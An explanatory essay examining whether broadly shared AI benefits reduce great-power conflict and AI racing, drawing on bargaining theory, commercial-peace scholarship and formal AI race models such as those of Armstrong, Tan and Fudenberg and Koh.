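# Whether broadly shared AI benefits reduce great-power conflict risk

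## What the claim is and how peace is supposed to follow

AI benefit sharing is any deliberate effort to widen international access to the gains from artificial intelligence. Governments and companies can do it by giving other countries computing power, data or training, by opening their AI systems to foreign users, or by sharing some of the income from AI. Great-power conflict is armed conflict, or a militarized crisis, between the most powerful states, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia. Many advocates of benefit sharing defend it as a matter of fairness and development. Some also argue that it would make the great powers less likely to fight or to rush dangerous AI into use.

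Officials make both the fairness argument and the security argument, often in similar words. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the first at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He said that AI must benefit all countries and warned that without international cooperation it could widen global inequality, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, made the second that September, telling the Security Council that exclusive technology blocs force states to choose sides and create serious dangers for global security, according to *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Goldstein and Salib (2025) make the peace claim most plainly in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They argue that if the United States and China obtained transformative AI at the same time, the balance of power between them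 would hold and the risk of war would fall considerably.

### Fewer wars, or less racing

Racing means developing AI faster or less safely than a state or company would choose if it did not fear a rival getting there first. Less racing and fewer wars are separate outcomes, but a race can itself start a war. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues in its conclusion that if artificial superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and governments know it, each has reason to see a rival's project as a threat to its existence and to consider stopping it by force. Anything that eased such a race would therefore remove one possible cause of war.

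War could still start for other reasons. Washington and Beijing could settle every question about AI and still fight over Taiwan. They could also race for decades without fighting, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Some policies might even reduce racing but make war more likely. If one state drew so far ahead that its rival gave up, the race would end, but the rival might fear for its survival and attack before the lead became permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes ways for the United States to reduce that fear.

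The evidence on war also differs from the evidence on racing. Great-power wars are rare, so researchers study what prevents them using long records of smaller disputes and the histories of particular wars. No race for general-purpose AI has finished yet, so the evidence on racing comes mostly from formal models and older technologies. Evidence that sharing benefits reduces one doesn't settle whether it reduces the other.

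### What sharing includes, and why states do it

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three types of benefit sharing. A state or company can share resources for building AI, meaning computing power, data, technical talent and knowledge of how to train models. It can share access to finished systems through applications, programming interfaces or openly downloadable models. Or it can share financial proceeds, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's gains under conditions of safety, and one of its three pillars is the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

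The form of sharing matters a great deal when the recipient is a rival. Computing power and know-how make the recipient a stronger competitor, and the giver cannot easily take them back. If the recipient instead uses AI on the giver's servers, the giver can cut off access. Money transfers no AI capability directly, but a promise of money from future profits is only as reliable as the giver.

Dennis and colleagues also distinguish three motives for sharing AI's benefits. The first is to support growth in low- and middle-income countries and protect workers whose jobs AI takes over. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical, and it is the only one that concerns conflict, though only in part. Its four aims are to draw countries into common safety standards, make losing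 an AI race seem less damaging, spread defensive tools against cyberattacks and epidemics, and strengthen partnerships between states.

Sharing benefits to make losing the AI race less harmful directly addresses the incentive to race. Sharing AI to build partnerships may work against peace between great powers, since a state can do so to limit a rival's influence in other countries. A large benefit-sharing programme could therefore do a lot of good without anyone having designed it to keep the peace.

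### Who receives

When the recipient is the rival great power, the argument is fairly direct. The state ahead in AI (the leader) guarantees the state behind (the laggard) a share of the gains. This shrinks the prize gap, the difference between what the winner and the loser of the race end up with. A laggard that believes the guarantee has less reason to cut corners to catch up, and less reason to attack the leader's data centres while it still can. The leader can then spend more time on safety, because no close rival is taking reckless risks.

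Every step after the first depends on the lagging state believing that the leader is really sharing. Goldstein and Salib point out that a state could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. They propose a joint US–China laboratory that would be the best in the world, with the two governments splitting the computing power for running its models about equally. For a world in which the United States dominates AI, Dennis and colleagues consider the more modest option of restricted, conditional sharing with competitor states, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests are safe. They expect this to face greater political and security difficulties than sharing with anyone else.

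When third countries receive the benefits, the path is longer. Rich states or companies extend AI to poorer countries, which use it and grow faster. Growth makes these countries more stable, so they fight fewer civil wars and fewer wars with their neighbours. The great powers then have fewer local wars to be drawn into on opposite sides, and fewer occasions to confront each other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) addresses this last step in its first hypothesis, that conflicts among lesser powers make great-power conflict more likely. Even if that is right, the earlier steps need support of their own. If, for illustration, each of the five links had a 0.7 probability of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in six.

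A state can also share the gains with its own citizens by redistributing income that AI has moved from workers to the owners of capital. This falls outside the international definition of benefit sharing, but it is part of what people may mean by "broadly shared" AI. The argument is that fewer people then lose their livelihood, politics stays calmer, and leaders gain less by blaming a foreign rival or starting a quarrel abroad. Dennis and colleagues cover the early part of this argument, warning that unemployment and inequality could bring polarisation and a backlash against AI. The step from an angry electorate to a war between great powers needs separate evidence. Governments have stronger incentives to share at home than abroad, as Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* notes, so domestic sharing may be the most likely kind.

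### Why war needs explaining

All of these paths assume that the gains from AI would change a government's decision to fight. How they would do so depends on why states fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the outcome that fighting would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what prevents such agreements.

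Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. A's expected payoff from fighting is 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, and B's is 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both of them. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If the prize is worth 1, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the costs of war to A and B. Its width is the sum of the two costs. In the example, if war costs each side 25 instead of 10, the range widens to 35 to 85.

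If war would bring any losses, there is a range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting, provided that their leaders do not seek risk and can divide what is in dispute. High stakes alone therefore do not explain war. Something must keep the two sides from finding a deal or from trusting it, and Fearon examines three possible obstacles.

One is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has reason to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. In the example above, suppose A and B each believe they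 would win with probability 0.7. If war costs each side 10, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 gives both sides 60. If war costs each side 25, each expects only 45, and both would accept any split that gives each between 45 and 55. A higher cost of war widens the range of deals both sides would accept, so a deal can exist even when they misjudge their chances.

The next is a commitment problem, in which two sides never make a deal that would benefit both because at least one will later have reason to break it. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin apparently wanted to defend Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to press for more. Preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later, has the same cause.

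Fearon's last candidate is an indivisible stake, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. He finds this less convincing, because states can usually add payments, link one issue to another or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. The idea still matters for AI, because some leaders talk as if AI were an indivisible prize. "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," President Trump told reporters in July 2026. Greminger (2026) quotes the remark with concern in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*.

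In this account, benefit sharing could work by raising the cost of war. If both states earn income from AI arrangements that a war would cut off, each state's cost might rise from 10 to 25, with the effect just described. The dependence has to be mutual, however. If only A's cost rises to 25, the range becomes 35 to 70, and B can now press A into deals that A would once have refused. War is still less attractive than before, but A has to make concessions to keep the peace. A government that foresees this may prefer not to become dependent.

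Sharing could also shrink the gap between what the winner and loser of a war receive. Suppose an agreement guarantees each side 30 of the 100 whatever happens, leaving only 40 to fight over. With war costing each side 10, A expects 14 from fighting and B expects 6. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 14 and 34 of the remaining 40, or 35 to 85 percent of it. The higher cost of war produced the same percentage range, because Fearon measures the cost of war relative to what the winner stands to gain. But this result holds only if the guarantee survives a war. If the winner can cancel it, the whole 100 is still at stake.

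The third way sharing could help, by making promises credible, supports the other two. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's account to AI, argues that a share in AI-driven abundance would be far more attractive than risking a nuclear war. But a state with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share, and nobody could punish it. Fearon's article offers a partial remedy, which is for a rising state to give up some of the sources of its new strength now, as European powers sometimes did when they allowed rivals "compensation" for their own territorial gains. What the rival already holds does not depend on a later promise. This favours sharing resources over promising money, though it also makes the rival stronger.

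### How researchers count conflict

Fearon's account identifies what could keep the peace, and researchers use the historical record to find out how often economic ties have done so. They usually study dyads, or pairs of states, and call one dyad observed for one year a dyad-year. The United States and China in 1990, for example, are one observation. The UN's 193 member states form 18,528 dyads, while the United States, China and Russia form only three, so statistical findings about dyads in general rest mostly on pairs that include no great power.

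Since wars are rare, many studies instead count militarized interstate disputes, cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Most of these fall far short of war. A factor that makes naval standoffs less frequent, for example, may or may not reduce the chance that one of them becomes a major war.

Economic interdependence is a relationship that would be costly for both sides to break. Researchers usually measure it by trade relative to national income. If two countries trade $50 billion a year, and their economies are worth $1 trillion and $5 trillion, that trade is 5 percent of income for the first and 1 percent for the second, so the second can end it more easily. The thesis that such ties make war less likely is called the commercial peace. It is the nearest thing to a tested version of the benefit-sharing claim, but it matches only loosely, because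 trade gives both partners something to lose in a war, whereas a one-way gift does so mainly for the receiver, and the giver saves money by ending the gift.

### Where the sides part

Supporters and doubters disagree first about how much military advantage advanced AI would give a state. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even massive growth from advanced AI would give a state no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary. If so, sharing that growth may do little for peace, because rivals had less to fear in the first place. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

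Several other disputes follow from the bargaining account:

- Do economic ties raise the cost of war enough to restrain great powers in particular, and did they do so in the past?
- Does a guaranteed share persuade a laggard to stop racing, or does it bring the laggard close enough to the front to race harder?
- Do governments care about what they gain in itself, or about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival?
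- Can a leader share enough to reassure a rival without handing over dangerous capability, and can it bind itself to keep sharing after it has won?
- Does faster growth in poorer countries calm rivalry between great powers, or give them more to compete over, and can UN development work make a difference to the answer?

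## The case that shared prosperity makes war a bad bargain

The belief that trading nations have good reason not to fight is much older than AI. The French judge and philosopher Montesquieu wrote in *Book Twenty* of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748, in a 2024 translation) that "the natural effect of commerce is to incline to peace." When two nations trade, one needs to buy and the other needs to sell, so each comes to depend on the other. Montesquieu did not think that commerce made people kind, and he complained that where the commercial spirit rules, people perform even the smallest acts of humanity for money.

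Immanuel Kant also relied on self-interest. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his 1795 essay on how states might end war, he argued that the spirit of commerce is incompatible with war and sooner or later takes hold in every state. He reasoned that governments depend on money, so they promote peace and mediate quarrels "without any moral urge". Kant thought this gave people enough reason to work for peace, though not enough to predict it. His argument doesn't depend on goodwill, which makes it attractive for rivals who distrust each other, as Washington and Beijing do.

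The British journalist Norman Angell applied the argument to the age of international finance. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), he argued that a modern state could no longer enrich its people by conquering another. In the preface to the 1913 edition, he described his argument as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile", though many later readers took him to mean that economic ties had made war impossible and concluded that the outbreak of war in 1914 had refuted him. He had already written in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912) that the illusion concerned war's benefits, not its likelihood. In a letter of March 1913, quoted in Wyne's *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion* (2014), he called war between Britain and Germany "extremely likely". Angell was partly to blame for the confusion. Wyne also cites his biographer's complaint about his "loose and alarmist language" and Angell's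 1914 remark that European powers would never fight each other again.

Angell himself thought war would remain possible for as long as leaders believed that conquest pays, even if they were wrong, so he put his hopes in changing public opinion. He said he would not cut Britain's defence budget "by a single sovereign" until all sides accepted his thesis (1914-1918-online, *Angell, Ralph Norman*, 2015). Similarly, a government convinced that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else may not be much reassured by profitable trade in AI services.

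### Why conquest might not pay

Angell asked what would happen if a German army emptied the Bank of England. Other British banks kept their reserves there, so customers would rush to withdraw their money and every bank would stop paying. Merchants around the world held bills payable in London, and those bills would become worthless. German firms relied on the same credit, and foreign investors would avoid a country that looted bank reserves. The German general in charge would lose his own bank balance at home. According to 1914-1918-online, Angell put Germany's loss at a thousand times its gain.

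He also argued that a country's wealth belongs to its people, who still own it after a conqueror annexes their province. When Germany took Alsace from France, he claimed, no ordinary German became any richer. He pointed out that investors paid 96 for Belgian government bonds with a 3 percent coupon and only 82 for German ones, for returns of about 3.1 and 3.7 percent. Investors evidently thought it safer to lend to a small, weakly armed country than to a major military power.

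The bond prices show that a country could have good credit without a large army, but not that an invader would leave its wealth alone, since treaties and the rivalry of larger powers also protected Belgium. 1914-1918-online calls this second argument the more contentious, and notes that if new territory brings a conqueror no benefit, then losing territory does a country no harm, and it has little reason to defend itself.

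Advanced AI could strengthen the case against conquest or undermine it. Where several countries each supply an essential part of the AI supply chain, a conqueror gains little by seizing one part. An advanced chip factory, for example, cannot run for long without foreign machines, spare parts and software. But Angell assumed that wealth depends on a population able to produce it. If AI systems and robots did most of the work, a conqueror would have less need of the inhabitants' cooperation. Wealth would then lie more in chips, power stations and mines, which an army can seize more easily than skills. Angell's argument would hold only if production still depended on willing people and on suppliers in many countries.

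### Who would press for peace

Governments may ignore losses that businesses notice at once. Angell imagined Britain capturing Hamburg's port and confiscating its property. The port's shares and bonds would become worthless, and the German banks and insurers that held them would fail. Those institutions owed money in London, so British banks would suffer too. Angell expected British financiers to oppose their own government until it restored the owners' rights.

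For the argument to hold, some firms must profit from the tie, see that war threatens their profits, and have influence over the government. Firms in the rival state need similar influence, or the pressure will restrain only one side. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer's *Investing in the Peace* (2001) reviews two scholars who reach different conclusions about such pressure. Etel Solingen argues that coalitions favouring open economies can support one another across borders and create regional zones of peace. Paul Papayoanou warns that exporters in a state content with the existing order may stop it from standing up to an ambitious rival, which can then threaten to cut off the trade.

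AI companies and their investors could become a lobby for peace if those on each side earned a good deal of money in the other's country. Selling AI only to friendly states would not create such a lobby. Some AI companies also sell to armed forces, so a firm that loses foreign customers in a crisis might gain military contracts. Such firms would use their influence for peace only if their foreign business were worth more to them than those contracts.

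### The income that war would cut off

The most familiar liberal argument is that states avoid war because of its opportunity cost, the income they would give up by fighting. The argument requires that the states depend on each other, that war ends the income, that neither state can quickly replace it, and that the leaders who decide on war care about the loss. Gartzke and colleagues note that the second condition doesn't always hold, citing evidence that states often keep trading with an enemy during a war.

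A seller can cut off access to an AI service that runs on its own servers, but not to a model that anyone can download, because existing copies would keep running through a war. Releasing models openly may spread benefits most widely, but it would put the least income at risk in a war.

Gartzke and colleagues accept that states with economic ties fight less, but doubt that opportunity cost is usually the reason. In their example, states A and B dispute $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost A $20 and B anything from $0 to $40, but only B knows its own cost. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. A offers $30, which is what B would expect to get from fighting if its cost were $20, the average. B fights if its cost is below $20, so the chance of war is one half.

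Now suppose that each side earns $10 from economic ties as long as they stay at peace. B has more to lose from war, but A knows this and cuts its offer to $20. B still fights if its cost is below $20, so the chance of war is still one half.

This result holds only if A aims its offer at the average opponent. If A instead chose the offer with the highest expected payoff, it would offer $40 when there were no ties, because lowering the risk of war would be worth the extra $10. The chance of war would then be a quarter. With the tie in place, A would also lose $10 by fighting, so it would have more reason to avoid war. Its best offer would still be $40, which B would now accept whatever its cost of fighting. Solomon Polachek and Jun Xiang made the general case in 2010, in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War in an Incomplete Information Game*. Opportunity cost therefore remains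 a plausible explanation for peace.

The same example can show how different kinds of benefit sharing would affect the risk:

| What happens in peacetime | A's best offer to B | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| There are no economic ties | $40 | 25% |
| A and B each earn $10 from a tie | $40 | 0% |
| B receives a benefit worth $10 that costs A nothing | $35 | 12.5% |
| A pays B $10 | $30 | 25% |

A plain payment from A to B doesn't change the risk of war, because A takes it back by offering B less. The risk falls when peace creates value that war would destroy. Access to AI services may do this better than money, since serving another foreign user often costs a company much less than the service is worth to that user. The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that it matters whether sharing creates new value or just moves money between states.

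Gartzke and colleagues accept that the cost of war alone can keep the peace in one case. If war would cost B between $50 and $90, B can expect to gain nothing or lose money by fighting, so it will accept any offer. They think nuclear war could be this costly but economic losses seldom are, except in minor disputes. To prevent a major war this way, AI would have to make both countries so much richer through their ties that losing the income would outweigh whatever they were fighting over.

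### Showing resolve without fighting

Gartzke and colleagues argue that economic ties mainly help governments show how determined they are. Words alone are unconvincing, because every government has reason to bluff. Suppose governments A and B are in a dispute, and B can cut its economic ties with A before A makes an offer. If war would do B great harm, B will keep the income from those ties and accept a poor deal. If B is ready to fight, it expects to lose that income anyway, so it gives up little by cutting the ties early. When B cuts them, A concludes that B is serious and offers enough to avoid a war.

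The signal works only if governments can interrupt the tie and both sides lose when they do. The paper compares a state that harms only itself to a man who cuts off his own limb to prove his resolve, then has to bargain with an uninjured opponent.

They offer two examples. In the Agadir crisis of 1911, France sent troops to Fez in Morocco, Germany demanded compensation, and war seemed close. French and British investors withdrew funds from German banks, causing a financial crisis there in September. In November, Germany accepted French control of Morocco. In 1956, Britain and France attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States sold pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund. Britain's reserves fell by 15 percent within a month, and it ordered a ceasefire.

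Both cases show that financial pressure can change a government's policy, but the target suffered much more than the side applying the pressure. That looks at least as much like coercion as like a costly signal. In the Suez case, the pressure also came from an ally, after the fighting had begun.

A government might be able to warn a rival without a military threat by partly suspending the AI services it supplies, if it could do so visibly and in stages, at a real cost to its own companies. But a country whose hospitals or power grid relied on foreign AI could take a sudden cut-off for the start of an attack. Repeated suspensions would also give it reason to build its own systems until it no longer relied on foreign ones.

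### Opportunity within countries

The political scientist Michael Mousseau's theory is the closest to the idea of *broadly shared* benefits because it starts from how people earn a living in their own country. In *Capitalist Development and Civil War*, Mousseau (2012) calls an economy contract-intensive when most people get their income, goods and services through voluntary contracts with strangers. Governments can regulate such an economy heavily, as Sweden's does.

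People who depend on strangers to honour contracts want courts that enforce the law impartially. They also want others to be free to take part in the market, because a larger market offers more choice. A richer market offers more opportunities, so they gain when others prosper, including foreigners. Voters reward leaders for growth at home and care little whether another market economy is growing faster. War harms potential customers, suppliers and employers, so the public has no interest in fighting other market economies.

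Mousseau contrasts this with economies in which most people depend on favours from relatives, patrons or political groups. Their security comes from the group, and state money that goes to one group is lost to the others. People have less reason to care about outsiders and are more open to leaders who warn against them.

Broadly shared income would not be enough to start this process. Mousseau argues that a country with high structural unemployment cannot have a contract-intensive economy, because workers with few possible employers cannot really choose. States that live largely on oil exports or foreign aid have the same struggle over state money if the government controls who receives it. A large AI dividend paid to a government could cause a similar struggle. If AI replaced most paid work and people lived on public payments, they might become richer and more equal without gaining the interest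 in peace that Mousseau describes, because they would no longer need strangers to hire them, even though they would still buy from them.

AI would instead have to give many more people a choice of jobs and customers. It might do this by helping small firms sell abroad or workers learn new trades. According to Mousseau, countries moved towards such economies through open frontier land, public spending that kept employment high, or the influence of neighbours with market economies. Many European governments spent this way after the Second World War.

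In *The Social Market Roots of Democratic Peace*, Mousseau (2009) reports that no two countries with contract-intensive economies had a fatal military clash between 1961 and 2001. Only eleven countries had such economies in 1960, and nine of them were the United States and its allies, so alliances may explain part of the record. In *The End of War*, Mousseau (2019) says war is impossible between countries with developed market economies, whereas Angell never called war impossible.

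His theory is less encouraging about today's great powers. In 2009 he judged that China and Russia lacked contract-intensive economies, and he expected the divide between them and the market powers to shape great-power politics over the next decade. He advised the market powers to support economic opportunity around the world instead of promoting democracy. If he is right, a deal that gave Beijing a share of AI revenue would do little for peace unless it changed how ordinary Chinese people earned their living.

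### Development and practical cooperation

Article 55 of the UN Charter (1945) commits the organisation to promoting higher living standards, full employment, and economic and social progress, to create the "stability and well-being which are necessary for peaceful and friendly relations among nations". Many of the UN's founders had seen the Depression of the 1930s bring mass unemployment, and aggressive governments come to power afterwards. The reasoning is that people without work or security are more likely to support such governments, so improving their lives removes a source of war.

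Article 55 of the UN Charter concerns well-being in every country, whether or not the countries trade with one another. It presents prosperity as necessary for peace, which leaves open that rich countries may still fight. To help in this way, AI would have to raise incomes where people are poor without destroying the jobs the UN's founders also wanted to protect.

The political theorist David Mitrany proposed a more gradual route in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He thought governments would not give up their sovereignty to a world state, but might let international agencies run particular services, such as railways, shipping or aviation. Each agency would have only the members and powers its task required. Under this theory, called functionalism, governments would assign more tasks to common agencies as people came to rely on them, and the habit of working together would slowly change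 what citizens wanted from their states. Trade gives governments more to lose from war even if their aims stay the same, whereas Mitrany hoped cooperation would change those aims.

An agency that used AI to detect epidemics or forecast floods for all its members would follow Mitrany's method. A joint US–China laboratory of the kind Goldstein and Salib propose would be a much harder place to begin, because it would put the technology the two governments most want to control under shared management. The method is also slow. Habits of cooperation may take decades to form, while governments could make their most dangerous decisions about AI within a few years.

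## The case that a shared prize slows the race

Mitrany's kind of cooperation may take decades to change what governments want. Guaranteeing the loser of an AI race a share of the gains could work faster, because it would change what governments expect from losing. If defeat means lasting subordination to a rival, even a government that fears an accident may think a reckless attempt to win is the better gamble.

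Nearly all the support for this argument comes from mathematical models that economists and philosophers have built. The models are most useful for working out how large the share must be for the argument to hold and which assumptions it depends on.

### How fear of losing makes the leader careless

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman introduced the original model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails to do so, disaster strikes everyone.

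A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1, and the team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the laggard can catch up only by choosing *s* − 0.3, which gives it an expected payoff of *s* − 0.3 if it wins. If it accepts defeat, it expects (1 − *e*) × *s*. It accepts defeat only if *s* is no more than 0.3/*e*, so that is the highest level the leader can choose without risking a challenge. When *e* is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If a guaranteed share lowers *e* to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. When *e* is 0.3, the leader can be completely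 safe.

The guarantee has to be much larger in a close race. If the lead is only 0.05, an *e* of 0.5 still leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, merging their projects or sharing technologies and discoveries. But sharing technology may also shrink the lead. If it halved both the enmity and the lead in the example, the leader would be no safer.

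### When each side copies the other

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses similar payoffs for two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically relevant work. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the prize gap. *W* runs from 0, when winning brings no advantage, to 1, when the winner takes everything.

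A simplified illustration shows what *W* does. Suppose that each state that races leaves an 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, independently of the other, and that a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. A state that races alone wins 70 percent of the time. If both race or both pause, the odds are even. One state's expected payoffs are then:

| | *W* = 0.9 | *W* = 0.58 | *W* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
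| Both states pause | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Both states race | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

When *W* is 0.9, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.40 each, although they would get 0.55 each if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is always better if *W* is above about 0.61, and pausing is always better if *W* is below about 0.55. Between those values, each state does best to copy the other, so it pauses if it trusts its rival to pause. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma of this kind.

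In the illustration, the loser's payoff rises without reducing the winner's. If the loser's share instead came out of the winner's gains, the loser would need about 28 percent of the total for a mutual pause to hold, and about 31 percent for restraint to be the better choice whatever the rival did. These figures depend on the invented odds, but they suggest that rivals might not have to split the prize equally.

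Roussel and colleagues use a fuller model, in which only the winner's safety matters and a catastrophe can be much worse than a safe victory is good. By their formula, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race can sustain a pause if each thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If *W* falls to 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.8, so sharing the prize would allow a pause between governments that fear catastrophe only half as much. Sharing would rarely persuade a state to pause alone, because the threshold for pausing while a rival races is 8.9 when the winner takes all and 5.9 when *W* is 0.7.

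The lagging state is also harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 73 percent of the time if both paused. The leader will keep to a mutual pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 0.4 times as bad as winning would be good, while the laggard must think it would be at least 2.8 times as bad. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the laggard's threshold to 1.7, which is still far above the leader's. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a pause at present, but that there will be more as fear of losing control of AI spreads. They rely partly on surveys of researchers and the public, whose fears governments may not share.

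*W* reflects money, how hostile the states are, and how quickly a lead in AI becomes a military advantage. A promise of income or cheap access to AI mainly changes the benefits that spill over to the loser. How much this could reduce *W* depends on whether states want wealth or dominance.

### When nobody is deterred by a catastrophe that everybody shares

In the models discussed so far, fear of catastrophe encourages restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fear can stop affecting states' decisions once a race is under way. In the model, two states are each close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. The AGI is worth *V*, costs *I* to deploy, and is safe with probability *π*. If it is unsafe, each state loses *D*. If it is safe, the state that deploys second receives a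 share *S* of its value.

The state that deploys first can expect (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the other can expect *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same for both, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. The state prefers to go first when *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

For example, suppose *I* is 10, *π* is 0.8, *D* is 200 and the loser gets nothing. Each state prefers to go first once the AGI is worth more than 12.5. But a 20 percent chance of losing 200 adds 40 to the expected cost, so deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the AGI is worth more than 62.5. Between 12.5 and 62.5, a state deploys an AGI even though it expects to end up worse off, because it expects to be even worse off if its rival deploys first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If *D* doubles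 to 400, the region stretches from 12.5 to 112.5. In this model, the race would therefore continue even if a serious accident convinced both governments that AGI was more dangerous than they had thought.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn similarly found in 2026 that companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Dziuda explains that they do so "because other firms are racing."

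Sharing the prize closes the suicide region because it makes going second more attractive. Tan calculates that the loser's share must be at least

*S*\* = (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)

In the example this is 40/90, or about 44 percent. With that share, neither state prefers to go first until the AGI is worth 112.5, which is also the value at which deploying it starts to benefit the two states taken together. Giving the loser 10 percent raises the point at which states start to race only from 12.5 to 15.6. The share that Tan's formula requires also depends on the danger. It is 22 percent if *D* is 20 and approaches one half as *D* grows, so the states need a nearly equal split when the danger is greatest.

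Even an equal split may fail if each government thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose each gives its own system an 85 percent chance of being safe and its rival's an 80 percent chance. Going first then seems to reduce the expected loss by 5 percent of 200, or 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. Each state would want to go first however little the AGI was worth, even with an equal split. The governments would also need evidence that their safety measures were equally good.

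Tan's result assumes that if a state waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system, so waiting protects nobody. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the state would avoid the catastrophe, and the size of *D* would matter again. Tan makes the same point about nuclear weapons. A state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

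### When a shared catastrophe does restrain

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, study an earlier decision, in which two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up at the expense of safety. One country reaches AGI first, and the other gains something by adopting it later. The countries tend to race when the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. A larger benefit for the second country would reduce the advantage of being first, so sharing should help here too.

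Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries that can still choose whether to start a race, whereas Tan describes a race in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. Root (2026), another RAND author, also suggests in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

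Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that develop AI and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profits grow as it becomes more capable and shrink as its rival does.

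The outcome depends on how high the risk is. In one example, a company's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, and safety research advances at half the companies' top speed. The example compares two simple strategies, racing and keeping pace with safety research. If the rate of disaster is below 0.5, only racing is stable. Between 0.5 and 1, each strategy is stable if both companies follow it. Above 1, only keeping pace is stable. In the middle range, a company that briefly slows down while its rival keeps racing earns slightly less than if it had raced, 0.340 against 0.345. Both companies would do better if both slowed down, and each can enforce this by threatening to race forever if the other resumes racing.

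Sharing the prize could help when the risk of disaster is moderate by making each company less afraid that the other will break away. It could not do much when the risk is low, because both companies then earn more if they both race than if they both slow down. Splitting the profits equally would leave them with the same reason to race, since it wouldn't make either company care more about a disaster.

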